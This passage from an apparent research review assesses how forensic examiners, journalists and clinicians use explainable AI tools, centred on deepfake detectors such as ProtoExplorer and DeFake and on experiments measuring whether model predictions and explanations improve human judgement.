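| Users' opinions | 65.4% |
| Inspection of the tool's own output | 30.8% |
| Performance of the algorithms | 19.2% |
| Users' performance | 15.4% |

Subramonyam and Hullman selected 52 visualisation papers that included an evaluation and explained how the tool could change a model. Only 19 of them (36.5%) described or measured how a user's action affected the model or its development, although most of the tools were meant to improve one or the other. Because of how the papers were selected, the share may be lower among visualisation papers in general.

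A newer survey, *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, claims to provide "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning, but its main figures are counts of user actions. An expert who edits a label or adjusts a setting changes the model's development, but researchers still have to test whether the model improved.

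Domain experts, who know the subject of the data, seldom help design these tools. Of the 52 papers Subramonyam and Hullman reviewed, at most ten involved domain experts in deciding what the tool should do, while at least 26 involved machine-learning experts. In three papers, the authors served as the experts. Several papers used the same experts to design and evaluate a tool, which makes a favourable result more likely.

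Domain experts appear more often in research on explanations in general, though still in a minority of studies. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies, of which 57 reported participants' knowledge of the subject and 35 (29% of the 121) included domain experts. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and two used people with experience of the subject or of AI. The studies that measure overreliance most carefully therefore rarely include the intended users of specialised video tools.

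A recognised problem in medical studies is that some participants lack relevant knowledge. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) assessed 274 papers and kept 82 user studies. It excluded 84 papers because they had no user study and another 18 because their participants lacked the knowledge for the task, such as people with no medical training evaluating a breast cancer model.

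User evaluations also commonly involve small groups. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) found user evaluations in 25 of 48 papers on tools that combine language models with visualisation. These evaluations had a median of 12 participants, and eight of them included experts. A study with 12 participants can reveal many faults in an interface, but it seldom provides enough data to judge accuracy.

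*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest estimate of how often researchers test with people. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 used terms that suggested an evaluation with people. They read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and would have missed a user study described only in the body of a paper. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

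Thirteen of the 128 studies did not report how many people took part, and several relied on only two or three domain experts. In many studies, participants only had to say whether they found something explainable, or choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one.

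## What happened when forensic experts and journalists used these tools?

The forensic examiners who tried ProtoExplorer liked searching a video with it, but they often couldn't see why its detector had matched two pieces of footage. In role-played news scenarios, journalists with access to a detector called DeFake usually tried their ordinary checks first, and a few then trusted the software too much. Neither study compared participants with people working without the tool.

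### Five examiners try ProtoExplorer

De Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues tested the system with five video examiners who had each worked at the Netherlands Forensic Institute for more than nine years. All five had looked for deepfakes in forensic work and knew about deep learning models. They used several automatic detectors but relied heavily on inspecting the footage themselves. Few clinicians or biologists know as much about neural networks, so a display that confused these five would probably confuse many other domain experts.

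Each examiner had an individual session of 90 to 110 minutes. It began with ten minutes on how prototype models work and a demonstration of 10 to 15 minutes. The examiner then spent 30 to 40 minutes on four tasks while thinking aloud:

1. Inspect the model's prototypes, confusion matrix and ROC curve.
2. Analyse a disputed video without knowing whether it was pristine or manipulated.
3. Delete or replace prototypes to make the predictions easier to interpret, while keeping an eye on the model's performance.
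4. Analyse the disputed video again with the refined model and compare the results.

An interview of 15 to 20 minutes followed. The researchers transcribed the recordings and sorted the remarks by topic.

The examiners always used the original model before the refined one. If an examiner found the refined model's explanation clearer, the new prototypes may have helped, or the examiner may have known the footage better by then.

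### What worked

The examiners valued the option to select and adjust a range of frames and see the average prediction for that range alone. One said that no other deepfake software they knew could do this. They also liked seeing the scores for both classes together, with the prototypes that contributed most to each. The detector's probability depends on the difference between the two scores, so an examiner who saw only the "manipulated" score could easily overstate the evidence of manipulation.

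When a passage needed a closer look, the examiners switched to the scores for the frame on screen and studied which part of the face the detector had compared with each prototype. They moved easily between a prototype's animation and its still frames. They also found it useful to see how an edit would affect the model before confirming the edit.

Many of their requests were practical. They wanted to hide panels to make room, step through the video frame by frame, and enlarge images without interpolation. Interpolation creates new pixels by blending neighbouring ones, which can blur an edge that an examiner is checking for signs of manipulation.

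The sessions are good evidence that experienced examiners can operate the software after a short demonstration, but weaker evidence that it helps them. For example, the examiners called both ways of viewing the scores useful, though they were answering a question from the researchers.

### Where the explanations broke down

The examiners kept returning to the comparison between the disputed face and the prototypes. ProtoExplorer's maps showed that the detector sometimes compared different parts of the face. De Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues suggest that optical flow may be one reason, since the detector compares movement as well as appearance. The software displayed the flow fields, but the examiners found the comparison of movement hard to understand. The researchers concluded that prototypes with movement did not fully provide the promised explanations that people can understand by looking.

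Besides the near-duplicate prototypes mentioned earlier, the examiners found that some parts of the face had no prototype. This is a serious gap for a witness who has to account for the whole face.

The prototypes for the two classes could also show different parts of the face. If the main "manipulated" prototype shows a chin and the main "pristine" one shows a nose, the examiner can compare the disputed chin with a fake chin but not with a genuine one. A strong match might then mean only that both images show chins.

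The examiners found it difficult to choose a replacement prototype because the suggested candidates were hard to interpret and often looked alike. They wanted to search instead by facial region, skin tone or head angle, and when they replaced a "manipulated" prototype, they looked for one with a typical deepfake flaw. One examiner proposed starting with no prototypes and adding examples of specific flaws one at a time. DPNet can't do this because it needs an initial set, but de Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues suggest a related project in which experts would build a collection of good examples and developers would then adapt the detector to it.

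The first version labeled a prototype's contribution to the final score "similarity", and some examiners weren't sure whether a high value was good or bad. The label could also mislead, because a close match with a low weight contributes little to the score. An examiner who read that contribution as similarity would think the patches barely resembled each other.

The examiners also said that many users would be content with a simple label of "pristine" or "manipulated". That may be enough for someone sorting through a large collection, but an examiner who has to give reasons in court needs more than a label.

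### The revised version

De Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues changed the software after the first sessions. The table lists the main changes, apart from the faster refitting of edited models described earlier.

| Problem in the first version | Change |
|---|---|
| The relevance maps were unclear and spatially imprecise | Maps made with Prototypical Relevance Propagation |
| It was hard to choose among candidate prototypes | A UMAP plot of prototypes and candidates |
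| Some parts of the face had no prototype | A density plot of facial landmarks |
| It was unclear whether the confusion matrix showed a change or a new total | Green for improvements and red for declines |
| The model's characteristics appeared as text | A radar plot |

The researchers then showed the new version to the examiners and interviewed them. The examiners confirmed that most of the changes were useful, but they couldn't tell what the UMAP plot depicted and needed more guidance to pick candidates from it. They had asked for a better way to search, but the plot arranges candidates by the detector's measure of similarity, not by region or flaw. They again asked for a search by visible features, such as mouths or eyelashes, and also wanted the software to rank prototypes by their effect on performance.

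The landmark plot can't supply missing prototypes. Using this plot, the researchers found that prototypes remained unevenly spread over the face whether they changed the weights of the loss terms or added more prototypes. An examiner may therefore find no suitable prototype for the hairline.

The examiners also thought that police officers would need a different version of the software and that a clearer sequence of steps would help both groups.

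The second round had no hands-on tasks. Examiners can see from a demonstration that a relevance map looks sharper, but they would have to work through several videos to learn whether it leads them to the altered region more often. The study's strongest observations come from examiners using the software themselves, and are therefore about a version that the developers have since replaced.

### What the ProtoExplorer study can't show

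De Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues did not compare ProtoExplorer with the detectors already in use at the institute. They explain that those systems have different training data, networks and controls, and that none lets users interact with the model directly. If examiners had done better with ProtoExplorer, it would have been unclear which difference was responsible.

This is a fair objection to that comparison, but the researchers could have made a simpler one, between the full ProtoExplorer and a version that hid the prototypes and relevance maps and left only DPNet's scores on the timeline. Both versions would have had the same detector and training data.

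The study also did not measure accuracy. In the second task, the examiners did not know whether the video was genuine, so the researchers could have recorded who was right, but they report no verdicts. Even five correct verdicts would have been weak evidence that the tool helped, because examiners this experienced might have reached them just by watching the video.

Some of the researchers and participants were close colleagues. Two of the four authors list the institute as an employer, and all five participants worked there. One co-author gives expert evidence on deepfakes in court, and the first version of ProtoExplorer drew on his experience and on informal talks with others at the institute. Colleagues may be reluctant to criticise each other's work, and people trained in the same laboratory may share habits that examiners elsewhere do not, so the praise deserves some caution. The criticism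 is more convincing because the participants had reasons to be kind and the researchers had reasons to leave it out.

The paper calls ProtoExplorer a significant step towards closing the gap between automatic detection and the features that experts look for. The sessions show that gap in useful detail, but they don't measure how far the tool has closed it.

### Journalists verify videos in a role-playing game

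Journalists, by contrast, have to decide whether to publish a video that is already spreading. Sohrawardi, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied this decision in *Dungeons & Deepfakes*, using a game modelled on Dungeons & Dragons, in which a game master describes a situation and each choice has consequences. The journalists could consult DeFake, a deepfake detector that the research team had built for newsrooms.

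Scott Morgan, the first reporter to try an early version, describes a scenario in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes* in which he played an editor at a large news agency. A colleague showed him a tweet from Elon Musk's verified account, with a video, saying that Musk was stepping down as head of Tesla. Morgan could not reach Musk or Tesla's front office by phone, and a contact at the company knew nothing about it. The supposed successor's account had only one tweet.

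Throughout the game, Morgan could publish the story as real, publish it as fake or publish nothing. He held back while the tweet gathered 3,000 views in 15 minutes. Another tweet then blamed a hacker, and Tesla's shares fell by 5%. Morgan agreed to run a story about the hack, though he still hadn't reached anyone who could confirm it. The story turned out to be correct. In two later scenarios he used DeFake on videos about Anthony Fauci and a former campaign manager for Joe Biden. The software indicated that both were probably fake, but the circumstances had already made him suspicious.

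The full study included 24 US journalists. According to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists*, they first used traditional methods, such as calling established sources, and might use the detector when they ran into an obstacle or were short of time. They checked videos more thoroughly if publication could have a large social or political effect.

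A few journalists relied on DeFake too much, especially when its result matched their first impression. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) adds that this also happened when other checks had been inconclusive.

Agreement with a detector can make a journalist more confident than is justified. Suppose a journalist's first impression is wrong for 30 of 100 fake videos and the detector misses 20. If their mistakes are independent, both will take about 6 of the fakes for real. But a well-made fake may deceive both, so the number could be much higher. When both are wrong, the journalist may cancel a phone call that would have exposed the fake. The measures of relative reliance described earlier would not count this error, because they include only cases where the person and the model disagree at first.

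When the detector's result contradicted other evidence, it often "added to the participant's uncertainty", according to the researchers quoted in CJR. Some journalists began to doubt steps they had already taken, or became suspicious of other characters in the game. A wrong result could therefore lead a journalist to distrust good evidence, such as an eyewitness's truthful confirmation of a video.

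According to the published accounts, "a few" journalists relied too much on DeFake. If that meant three of the 24, the share among similar journalists could plausibly be from about 3% to 32%. All 24 had access to the tool, so we can't tell from the study what they would have decided without it. The researchers had also built DeFake, although their findings were not very favorable to it.

The game may have changed how people behaved. Morgan found it easier to be suspicious because he expected tricks, and he thought Sohrawardi might adjust the questions so that later players would be slower to see red flags. In a newsroom, a journalist may have no reason to question a video. But the game let the researchers watch each decision under pressure, which they could not have done by interviewing people about their ordinary work.

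Sohrawardi later also ran the role-play in Bangladesh. A CSIRO notice for a talk by Matthew Wright, one of DeFake's developers, mentions studies with 11 Bangladeshi journalists, 24 US journalists and 30 US intelligence analysts (*Towards an All in One Media Forensics Tool*, 2025). The Bangladeshi journalists were probably the ones who did the role-play. Across the two countries, use of the tool depended on time pressure, the likely impact of the story and whether there was an explicit suspicion about the video.

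The sessions also revealed *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's result instead of checking it oneself, and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. Both can produce the same behaviour. A journalist who suspects a fake and stops checking when DeFake's result supports that suspicion may be trusting the computer or just welcoming the support.

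The developers advised against releasing detectors to journalists who don't yet understand the technology's limits. They want the software to include an explanation of when it works well and when it is likely to fail, such as in poor light or after heavy compression. Sohrawardi argues in the University of Mississippi account that journalists should be able to verify anything from its context, though it will take longer without a detector.

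That may be too optimistic for a local newsroom. CJR describes an audio recording from January 2024 in which a Maryland school principal appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal denied it, and several outlets reported that nobody had verified the clip, but he still received death threats. Police, with help from two forensic experts and FBI consultants, established that an employee had created it with voice-cloning software.

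### When the flaws are no longer visible

Both studies assumed that software could help people notice signs of manipulation, but newer fakes may contain fewer visible signs. The prototypes in ProtoExplorer come from the FaceForensics++ dataset, whose fakes change the face or its expression in an existing video. A blurred edge around the chin can reveal where the new face meets the old footage. Current video generators can create the whole scene, so their videos may have no such edge.

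In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built a test from 271 real clips and 2,420 clips made with seven recent generators. Each clip lasts five seconds and shows one person speaking, for example at a podium or in a studio. The generators made some of the fakes from a written description of a real clip and others by continuing from a real clip's first frame. The researchers removed the sound.

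Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, labelled clips as real or fake. Each session had 30 clips, half of them fake, taken equally from DF26, DeepSpeak v2 and Celeb-DF++, a newer version of Celeb-DF. The 232 sessions came from an estimated 118 people. The volunteers recognised 76.0% of the real clips in DF26 but 52.6% of the fakes. They recognised 74.5% of the fakes from Celeb-DF++ and 69.8% of those from DeepSpeak v2. The paper's counts for individual generators give a slightly lower rate for DF26 fakes, 51.1% (588 of 1,151).

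The volunteers did better than chance on DF26. They called 52.6% of the fakes fake but only 24.0% of the real clips, and people who couldn't see any difference would have called both fake at about the same rate. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, the volunteers would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% on Celeb-DF++. Shykula and colleagues go too far in describing 52.6% as near chance, as does the paper's subtitle, which says that we can't tell fake from real anymore.

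Results varied widely between generators, which the averages don't show. The table gives the share of fakes that people caught and two detectors' AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 50. GenD-PE scores single frames and averages the results, while PwTF-DVD also analyses changes over time. The human and detector figures are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly.

| Generator and input | Fakes caught by people (%) | GenD-PE (AUC, %) | PwTF-DVD (AUC, %) |
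|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0, text | 76.5 | 66.5 | 34.5 |
| Wan 2.6, text | 75.2 | 88.3 | 71.6 |
| Kling 3.0, text | 58.5 | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| Veo 3.1, text | 47.5 | 76.6 | 26.7 |
| Wan 2.2, first frame | 33.6 | 66.1 | 87.7 |
| LTX 2.3, first frame | 25.2 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

People did no better than chance at distinguishing real footage from LTX clips made from a first frame, but both detectors ranked most of these fakes as more likely to be fake than real clips. Shykula and colleagues conclude that the detectors use traces that people can't see.

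An explanation that highlights part of the picture would be of limited use with such a clip. A relevance map might correctly show that the detector had used the speaker's cheek, but the examiner could replay the cheek at full resolution and still find nothing to point out to a judge. A matching prototype wouldn't help either if the shared trace was invisible in both excerpts.

The opposite happened with Grok's clips. People caught about three-quarters of them, but PwTF-DVD tended to rank them as more authentic than real footage. An examiner who looked only where this detector flagged manipulation could miss an obvious flaw.

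The volunteers, who were not forensic examiners, gave their overall impression of short, silent clips, typically within seconds, though they could replay each one up to ten times. An examiner with hours to spare might find a shadow or movement that the volunteers missed or, in a recording with sound, speech that doesn't match the lips. The results show how convincing the clips are at a quick viewing, but they don't establish the limit of what an expert can detect.

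Older detectors may also fail on these clips, regardless of how well they explain their results. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++. Their AUC ranged from 75.6 to 94.3 on Celeb-DF++, but from 44.0 to 69.7 on DF26. DPNet was not tested, but there is little reason to expect it to do better, since it was also trained on FaceForensics++ and had already struggled with the original Celeb-DF.

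Newer training data can help, but a laboratory can't assume that any recent collection of fakes will improve its detector. The researchers retrained GenD-PE on real and fake official statements, using fakes from only one generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and then tested it on the casual and studio clips. Its average AUC rose from 76.0 to 82.3, and its AUC on Grok's clips rose from 66.5 to 96.8. When they used fakes from Wan 2.2 instead, the average hardly changed, and with fakes from LTX 2.3 it fell to 72.3.

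An examiner couldn't make this kind of repair on ProtoExplorer's refinement screen, because it leaves the encoder unchanged. Developers would have to train a new model, and the examiner would then have to check its prototypes.

Not every disputed video will be like those in DF26. People still use software to alter faces in real recordings, and visible flaws remain useful evidence when they occur. But in the same experiment, people caught only 43.5% of the Celeb-DF++ face-swap clips made with a program called InSwapper.

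In the University of Mississippi's *Journalism Dean Works to Help Newsrooms Spot AI-Generated Fakes* (2026), Wright says that even trained experts struggle with some fakes. The page describes *Fake-Checking*, a book that advises journalists to combine technical tools with editorial judgement and checks on the source. A phone call to the person in the video can expose a fake with no visible flaw. A forensic examiner may have only the file and would then need other evidence of where it came from.

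## Do predictions and explanations make people judge video more accurately?

People often judge more accurately when they can see a classifier's prediction, especially if the classifier is much better at the task than they are. Explanations have less consistent effects. They helped people answer questions about cooking videos, but trainee cardiologists read heart scans less accurately with a heatmap. The main experiment on deepfakes tested a model's prediction without an explanation.

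### Cooking videos

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, tested predictions and explanations separately, two years before their paper on DETOXER. They recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person answered 20 yes-or-no questions about four cooking videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. There were four groups of 40:

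- One group had only the video.
- Another also saw the system's answer, which was right for 16 of the 20 questions.
- A third saw the answer and an explanation. Bars under the timeline marked the relevant passages, and a panel showed how strongly the system had detected each action, object and location.
- The last group saw the same answers, but with explanations that the system had produced for other questions.

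Seeing only the system's answer did not significantly change people's speed or accuracy. People with matching explanations made the fewest errors and worked faster than both groups without explanations. People who saw mismatched explanations made more errors than those who saw only the answer and those who had no help.

The matching explanations may have helped mainly as a search aid, because clicking a bar took the viewer straight to the relevant passage. No group in the experiment saw the bars without the scores, so we can't tell which part of the explanation was useful.

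People with mismatched explanations agreed with the system least often, so they must have rejected many correct answers. They also answered faster than people who saw no explanation. Nourani and colleagues suggest that these participants lost trust in the system and quickly dismissed its output. This is underreliance, whereas designers of such tools usually worry about overreliance.

The researchers also argue that the matching explanations helped people notice the system's mistakes, because people who saw them agreed with the system most often and made the fewest errors. The agreement rate doesn't support this. A perfect reviewer would have agreed with the system on 80% of the questions, and people who saw only its answers already agreed at about that rate. Anyone who agreed more often than that must have accepted some wrong answers. The explanations probably helped more by persuading people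 to accept correct answers.

Afterwards, participants tried to predict the system's answers to 20 new questions. The groups did about equally well, so there was no sign that explanations had improved people's general understanding of the system.

Bad explanations were easier to detect in the experiment than they would be in a forensic laboratory, because the mismatched explanations were about a different question, whereas a misleading relevance map may look plausible. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could quickly learn whether the explanations were any good, which an examiner with a disputed video may never find out.

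People's first experiences with a system can also affect how they use it. In a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, summarised in the 2024 survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, people who saw the system's strengths first trusted it too much and made significantly more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made significantly fewer errors, but underestimated the system. In related work that the 2020 paper mentions, the order in which people saw correct and incorrect predictions mattered more than explanations did. Introducing a deepfake detector with a series of successes could therefore make examiners less likely to catch its mistakes.

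### Heart scans

A conference abstract by Khan, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Abstracts from the British Society of Echocardiography annual meeting 2025*, reports a similar experiment with clinicians but leaves out many details. The researchers trained a network on ultrasound clips to distinguish hearts damaged by a heart attack from healthy ones, and kept 25 clips for testing. Eight trainee cardiologists viewed plain clips, clips with the model's prediction, and clips with both the prediction and a Grad-CAM heatmap.

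The trainees alone were right 77.0% of the time, and the model was right 80.0% of the time. Seeing the prediction did not improve the trainees' performance. Their accuracy with the heatmap was 72%. Their specificity, the share of healthy hearts they correctly identified, fell from 93.8% to 83.8% (p = 0.046). It is unclear from the abstract whether the 93.8% refers to the plain clips or those with a prediction, so the heatmap may not be responsible for the whole drop.

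The abstract also gives the model's accuracy as 92% when two camera views were combined. The 80% matches the results for the separate views, in which the model was right on 11 of 13 clips and 9 of 12, or 20 of 25 in all. These results imply that ten of the clips showed healthy hearts. If each trainee judged all ten in each condition, specificity fell from 75 correct judgements out of 80 to 67. A difference of eight judgements among eight people is weak evidence that heatmaps do harm in general.

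The heatmap could have misled the trainees when the model itself was wrong. In one of the two views, the model classified three of the five healthy hearts as damaged. A bright area on a healthy heart could look like a sign of damage, especially to someone still learning to read these scans. Khan and colleagues suggest that current explanations may not fit the way clinicians reason. Cardiologists look for abnormal movement in part of the heart wall, which a heatmap doesn't show.

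A much larger trial examined how cardiologists correct a model's measurements when the model gives no explanation. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (2023), He, Kwan and colleagues randomly assigned about 3,500 heart scans to either AI or a sonographer, the specialist who records the images, for a first estimate of the percentage of blood the left ventricle pumped out with each beat. Cardiologists then reviewed each estimate without knowing where it came from. They changed it by more than five percentage points in 16.8% of the AI group and 27.2% of the sonographer group.

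Fewer corrections could mean that the AI's estimates were better, or that the cardiologists failed to notice its errors. The first explanation is more likely, because the final results in the AI group were also slightly closer to an earlier cardiologist's independent reading. The cardiologists didn't know which estimates came from a computer, so they could not have been deferring to one. But the trial had no group in which cardiologists worked without a first estimate, so it doesn't show whether AI made them more accurate than working alone.

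### Photographs of eyes and skin

Still images are easier to test than video, and one experiment with them measured how predictions and explanations affected both accuracy and speed. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked six ophthalmologists with a median of nine years' experience to look for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. In each condition, they judged 60 photographs, of which the model had classified 45 correctly. The explanation was up to 12 boxes around the areas that contributed most to the model's score.

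| | Doctor alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

The prediction raised overall accuracy by 14.7 percentage points. The explanation added another 2.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. It appeared to help most with mild disease, where the signs are easy to miss, but the 11.6-point difference between the last two columns was not statistically significant either (p = 0.13).

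The explanation had a clearer effect on speed. It saved about four seconds per photograph compared with the prediction alone, probably because the doctors knew where to look. If they did the tasks in the order the paper lists them, practice may also have made them faster.

Djoumessi and colleagues found no sign that the model's wrong predictions made the doctors less accurate. But the model was wrong on only 15 photographs per condition, which gave 90 judgements from six doctors, so the study could have missed a moderate amount of overreliance. Three of the doctors also co-wrote the paper.

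*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a larger experiment by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) and finds that skin specialists were no more accurate with a model's explanations than with its diagnosis alone. Berger and colleagues report that 116 clinicians diagnosed photographs of moles and melanomas. Each clinician judged the same lesions three times, first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and then with an explanation as well. The explanation named the features the model had detected, in terms dermatologists use, and marked them on the photograph.

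The clinicians always saw the explanations last, after they had already seen the lesions twice, so any benefit from practice should have made the explanations look more helpful than they were. Chanda and colleagues say in their paper's title that their system "enhances trust and confidence", so the explanations seem to have made clinicians more confident but not more accurate.

### Does a prediction help people spot deepfakes?

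The main evidence comes from *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), by Groh, Epstein and colleagues. Participants watched a video, estimated the probability that it was a deepfake, saw a leading detector's estimate, and could then change their answer. According to *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), people were right 66% of the time on their own and 73% after seeing the detector's prediction.

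That paper gives the detector's own accuracy as 65%, while Berger and colleagues give it as 78%. Going by the 65% figure, people and detector together seem to have done better than either could alone, but the two figures refer to different videos. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 65% as an estimate for videos held back from training. The 78% is for the 54 videos in the experiment, of which the detector classified 42 correctly. A detector with 65% accuracy would do this well on 54 randomly chosen videos only about 3% of the time, so the videos in the experiment were probably easier for it than most.

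People's accuracy is best compared with 78%, the detector's accuracy on the videos they judged. Seeing the detector's prediction made people about seven percentage points more accurate, but on these videos they would have done even better by always accepting it.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment to measure how much people had used the detector. They defined the value of a piece of information as the increase in average score that a perfectly rational person could achieve by using it, compared with having no information. The detector's predictions contained about 65% of the total value available, a figure unrelated to the 65% accuracy. People's own answers contained about 15%, and their answers after seeing the prediction contained about 30%. People therefore left much of the information in the predictions unused.

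This standard is demanding because the ideal person in the calculation knows how often each kind of prediction was right on these videos, which the participants could not have known. The method is more useful for finding what people overlook. Guo and colleagues found that people could have improved more than the detector by considering whether a face flickered. A display that drew attention to flicker might therefore help, but the experiment didn't test one.

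The results may not apply to people who have no reason to suspect a fake. In *Diverse Misinformation*, people who had not been told to look for deepfakes recognised them with only 51% accuracy. *Is this real?* points out that some of the videos in Groh and colleagues' experiment showed well-known politicians, so viewers may have used what they knew about the speaker. The participants were also not forensic examiners.

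The published accounts also describe different groups of participants. *Diverse Misinformation* reports 9,492 people for this part of the experiment, and Guo and colleagues used data from 5,524. Berger and colleagues used only 304 because they limited their analysis to Prolific recruits in the control conditions who passed an attention check. The three papers' percentages are therefore not strictly comparable, although the detector's 78% doesn't depend on who took part.

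### Keeping the judgements separate

People and detectors often make different mistakes, so combining their answers can be more accurate than relying on either alone. *Deepfake detection* (2020) compared people with two detectors on 120 videos and found that the detectors struggled with fakes that people found very easy to spot. Shykula and colleagues found a similar mismatch with Grok's clips. But if a person sees the detector's answer before deciding, the two judgements are no longer independent.

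Berger and colleagues tested a procedure called the *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and a model each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the model's answer.

Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. There are three ways for the procedure to reach the right answer:

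- The first person and the model are both right: 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.560.
- The first person is right, the model is wrong and the second person is right: 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.098.
- The first person is wrong, the model is right and the second person is right: 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.168.

These add up to 82.6%. Suppose instead that one person gets the model's answer as advice. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. At these rates, the person in the example would be right 75.4% of the time (0.560 + 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.34), which is less than the model alone.

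In practice, the model's errors and people's errors are not independent, because cases the model gets wrong are often hard for people too. When the first person and the model disagreed, the second person agreed with the model 71% of the time if it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time if it was wrong. Using these rates instead of 70% lowers the procedure's accuracy in the example to 79.6%, which is still about four points better than advice.

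This is close to what Berger and colleagues found. They simulated the procedure using answers that people had given in earlier experiments. Averaged over the ten datasets, the procedure was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the model's advice (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). For Groh and colleagues' deepfakes, the advantage was 4.6 points (1.1 to 7.8).

The comparison favours the procedure in one respect, because the procedure needed a second person for 42% of the deepfake videos, while each advised participant worked alone. A fairer test would let advised participants consult a colleague when they disagreed with the model.

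The advantage was also larger for less skilled participants. For the third who were worst at spotting deepfakes, the procedure was 8.4 points better than advice. For the best third, it was only 0.9 points better, which could be due to chance. Skilled examiners might therefore gain little accuracy from keeping their judgements separate.

When the model was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people alone. If the first person makes the same mistake as the model, nobody looks at the case again. A laboratory that especially wanted to avoid accepting a detector's errors would also need to send a second examiner some of the cases where the first person and the model agree.

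In one of the datasets, from Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), 21 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, diagnosed growths in 504 video clips. Ten had at least five years' experience and 11 had performed fewer than 500 examinations. In the first session, software only drew a box around the growth. At least two weeks later, the endoscopists judged the same clips while also seeing the model's diagnosis, which was right 79% of the time.

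For the experienced doctors, combining independent judgements was 2.2 points more accurate than giving advice (0.9 to 3.5). For the others, the difference was 1.1 points and could be due to chance. These gains were smaller than for deepfakes, but they took less extra work because only 20% to 25% of clips needed a second doctor.

Advice still made weak, average and strong performers more accurate than they were without it. This result combines five of the datasets, which came from experiments, including the endoscopy and deepfake ones, where the same people judged cases with and without advice.

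### Feedback for trainee surgeons

Explanations can also help people learn from video of their own work. *Explainable AI for Automated User-specific Feedback in Surgical Skill Acquisition* (Gomez, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 medical students who practised stitching a wound on a training board. Software analysed a video of each student's hands and found the three movements that differed most from those of five experts. It measured how far the hand was turned and how far apart the thumb and index finger were.

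The researchers randomly assigned half the students to see an expert perform a complete stitch. The other half saw short clips of the expert performing the three movements, with written comments, for example that the student's right hand was turned further than the experts' while tying the knot. The effects of the prediction and its explanation can't be separated here, because the comparison group received neither.

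On average, the students with explained feedback moved closer to the experts' measurements, and those with the ordinary video moved further away. But the results varied so much between students that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). Both groups became more confident, from an average of 3.6 to 4.9 out of 10, and reported less mental effort. Since this happened in both groups, it may reflect practice.

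With so few students, Gomez and colleagues could have detected only a very large benefit. They also point out that beginners may be too busy learning the basic steps to use detailed advice, and that the students had only two attempts after first seeing the feedback. The measurements are also limited, because the software used a single camera without depth information, and matching an expert's average hand angle doesn't necessarily mean a student tied a better knot.

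### Why the results differ

How much predictions help depends largely on how much more accurate the model is than the person. The ophthalmologists were right on 61.1% of photographs and the model on 75%, so they could gain a lot by following it. The trainee cardiologists were only three percentage points less accurate than their model, and its prediction did not help them. If a person is as accurate as the model, its advice can help only if the person can tell when it is right. Berger and colleagues found that people are generally poor at this, and that explanations did not consistently make them better.

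The explanations also differed in how easily people could check them. In the cooking experiment, anyone could play a marked passage and see whether it showed an orange on a plate. The ophthalmologists could examine each box for a small bleed or another known sign of disease. In a separate test on photographs that doctors had annotated, 96% of the boxes contained such a sign. A heatmap on a beating heart is harder to check because the viewer has to work out which movement the model responded to. Forensic examiners had the same difficulty with ProtoExplorer when it matched two excerpts by movement.

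When people can't check an explanation, its presence alone may persuade them. In an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), participants identifying fake hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time by themselves, while the model was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues' figures imply that people were about 11 points more accurate with the model's answer and a heatmap over the words than with the answer alone. A random heatmap still raised their accuracy by about seven points. A meaningless explanation can therefore make people follow a model more often. This helped participants because the model was usually right, but with a less reliable model it could make them less accurate.

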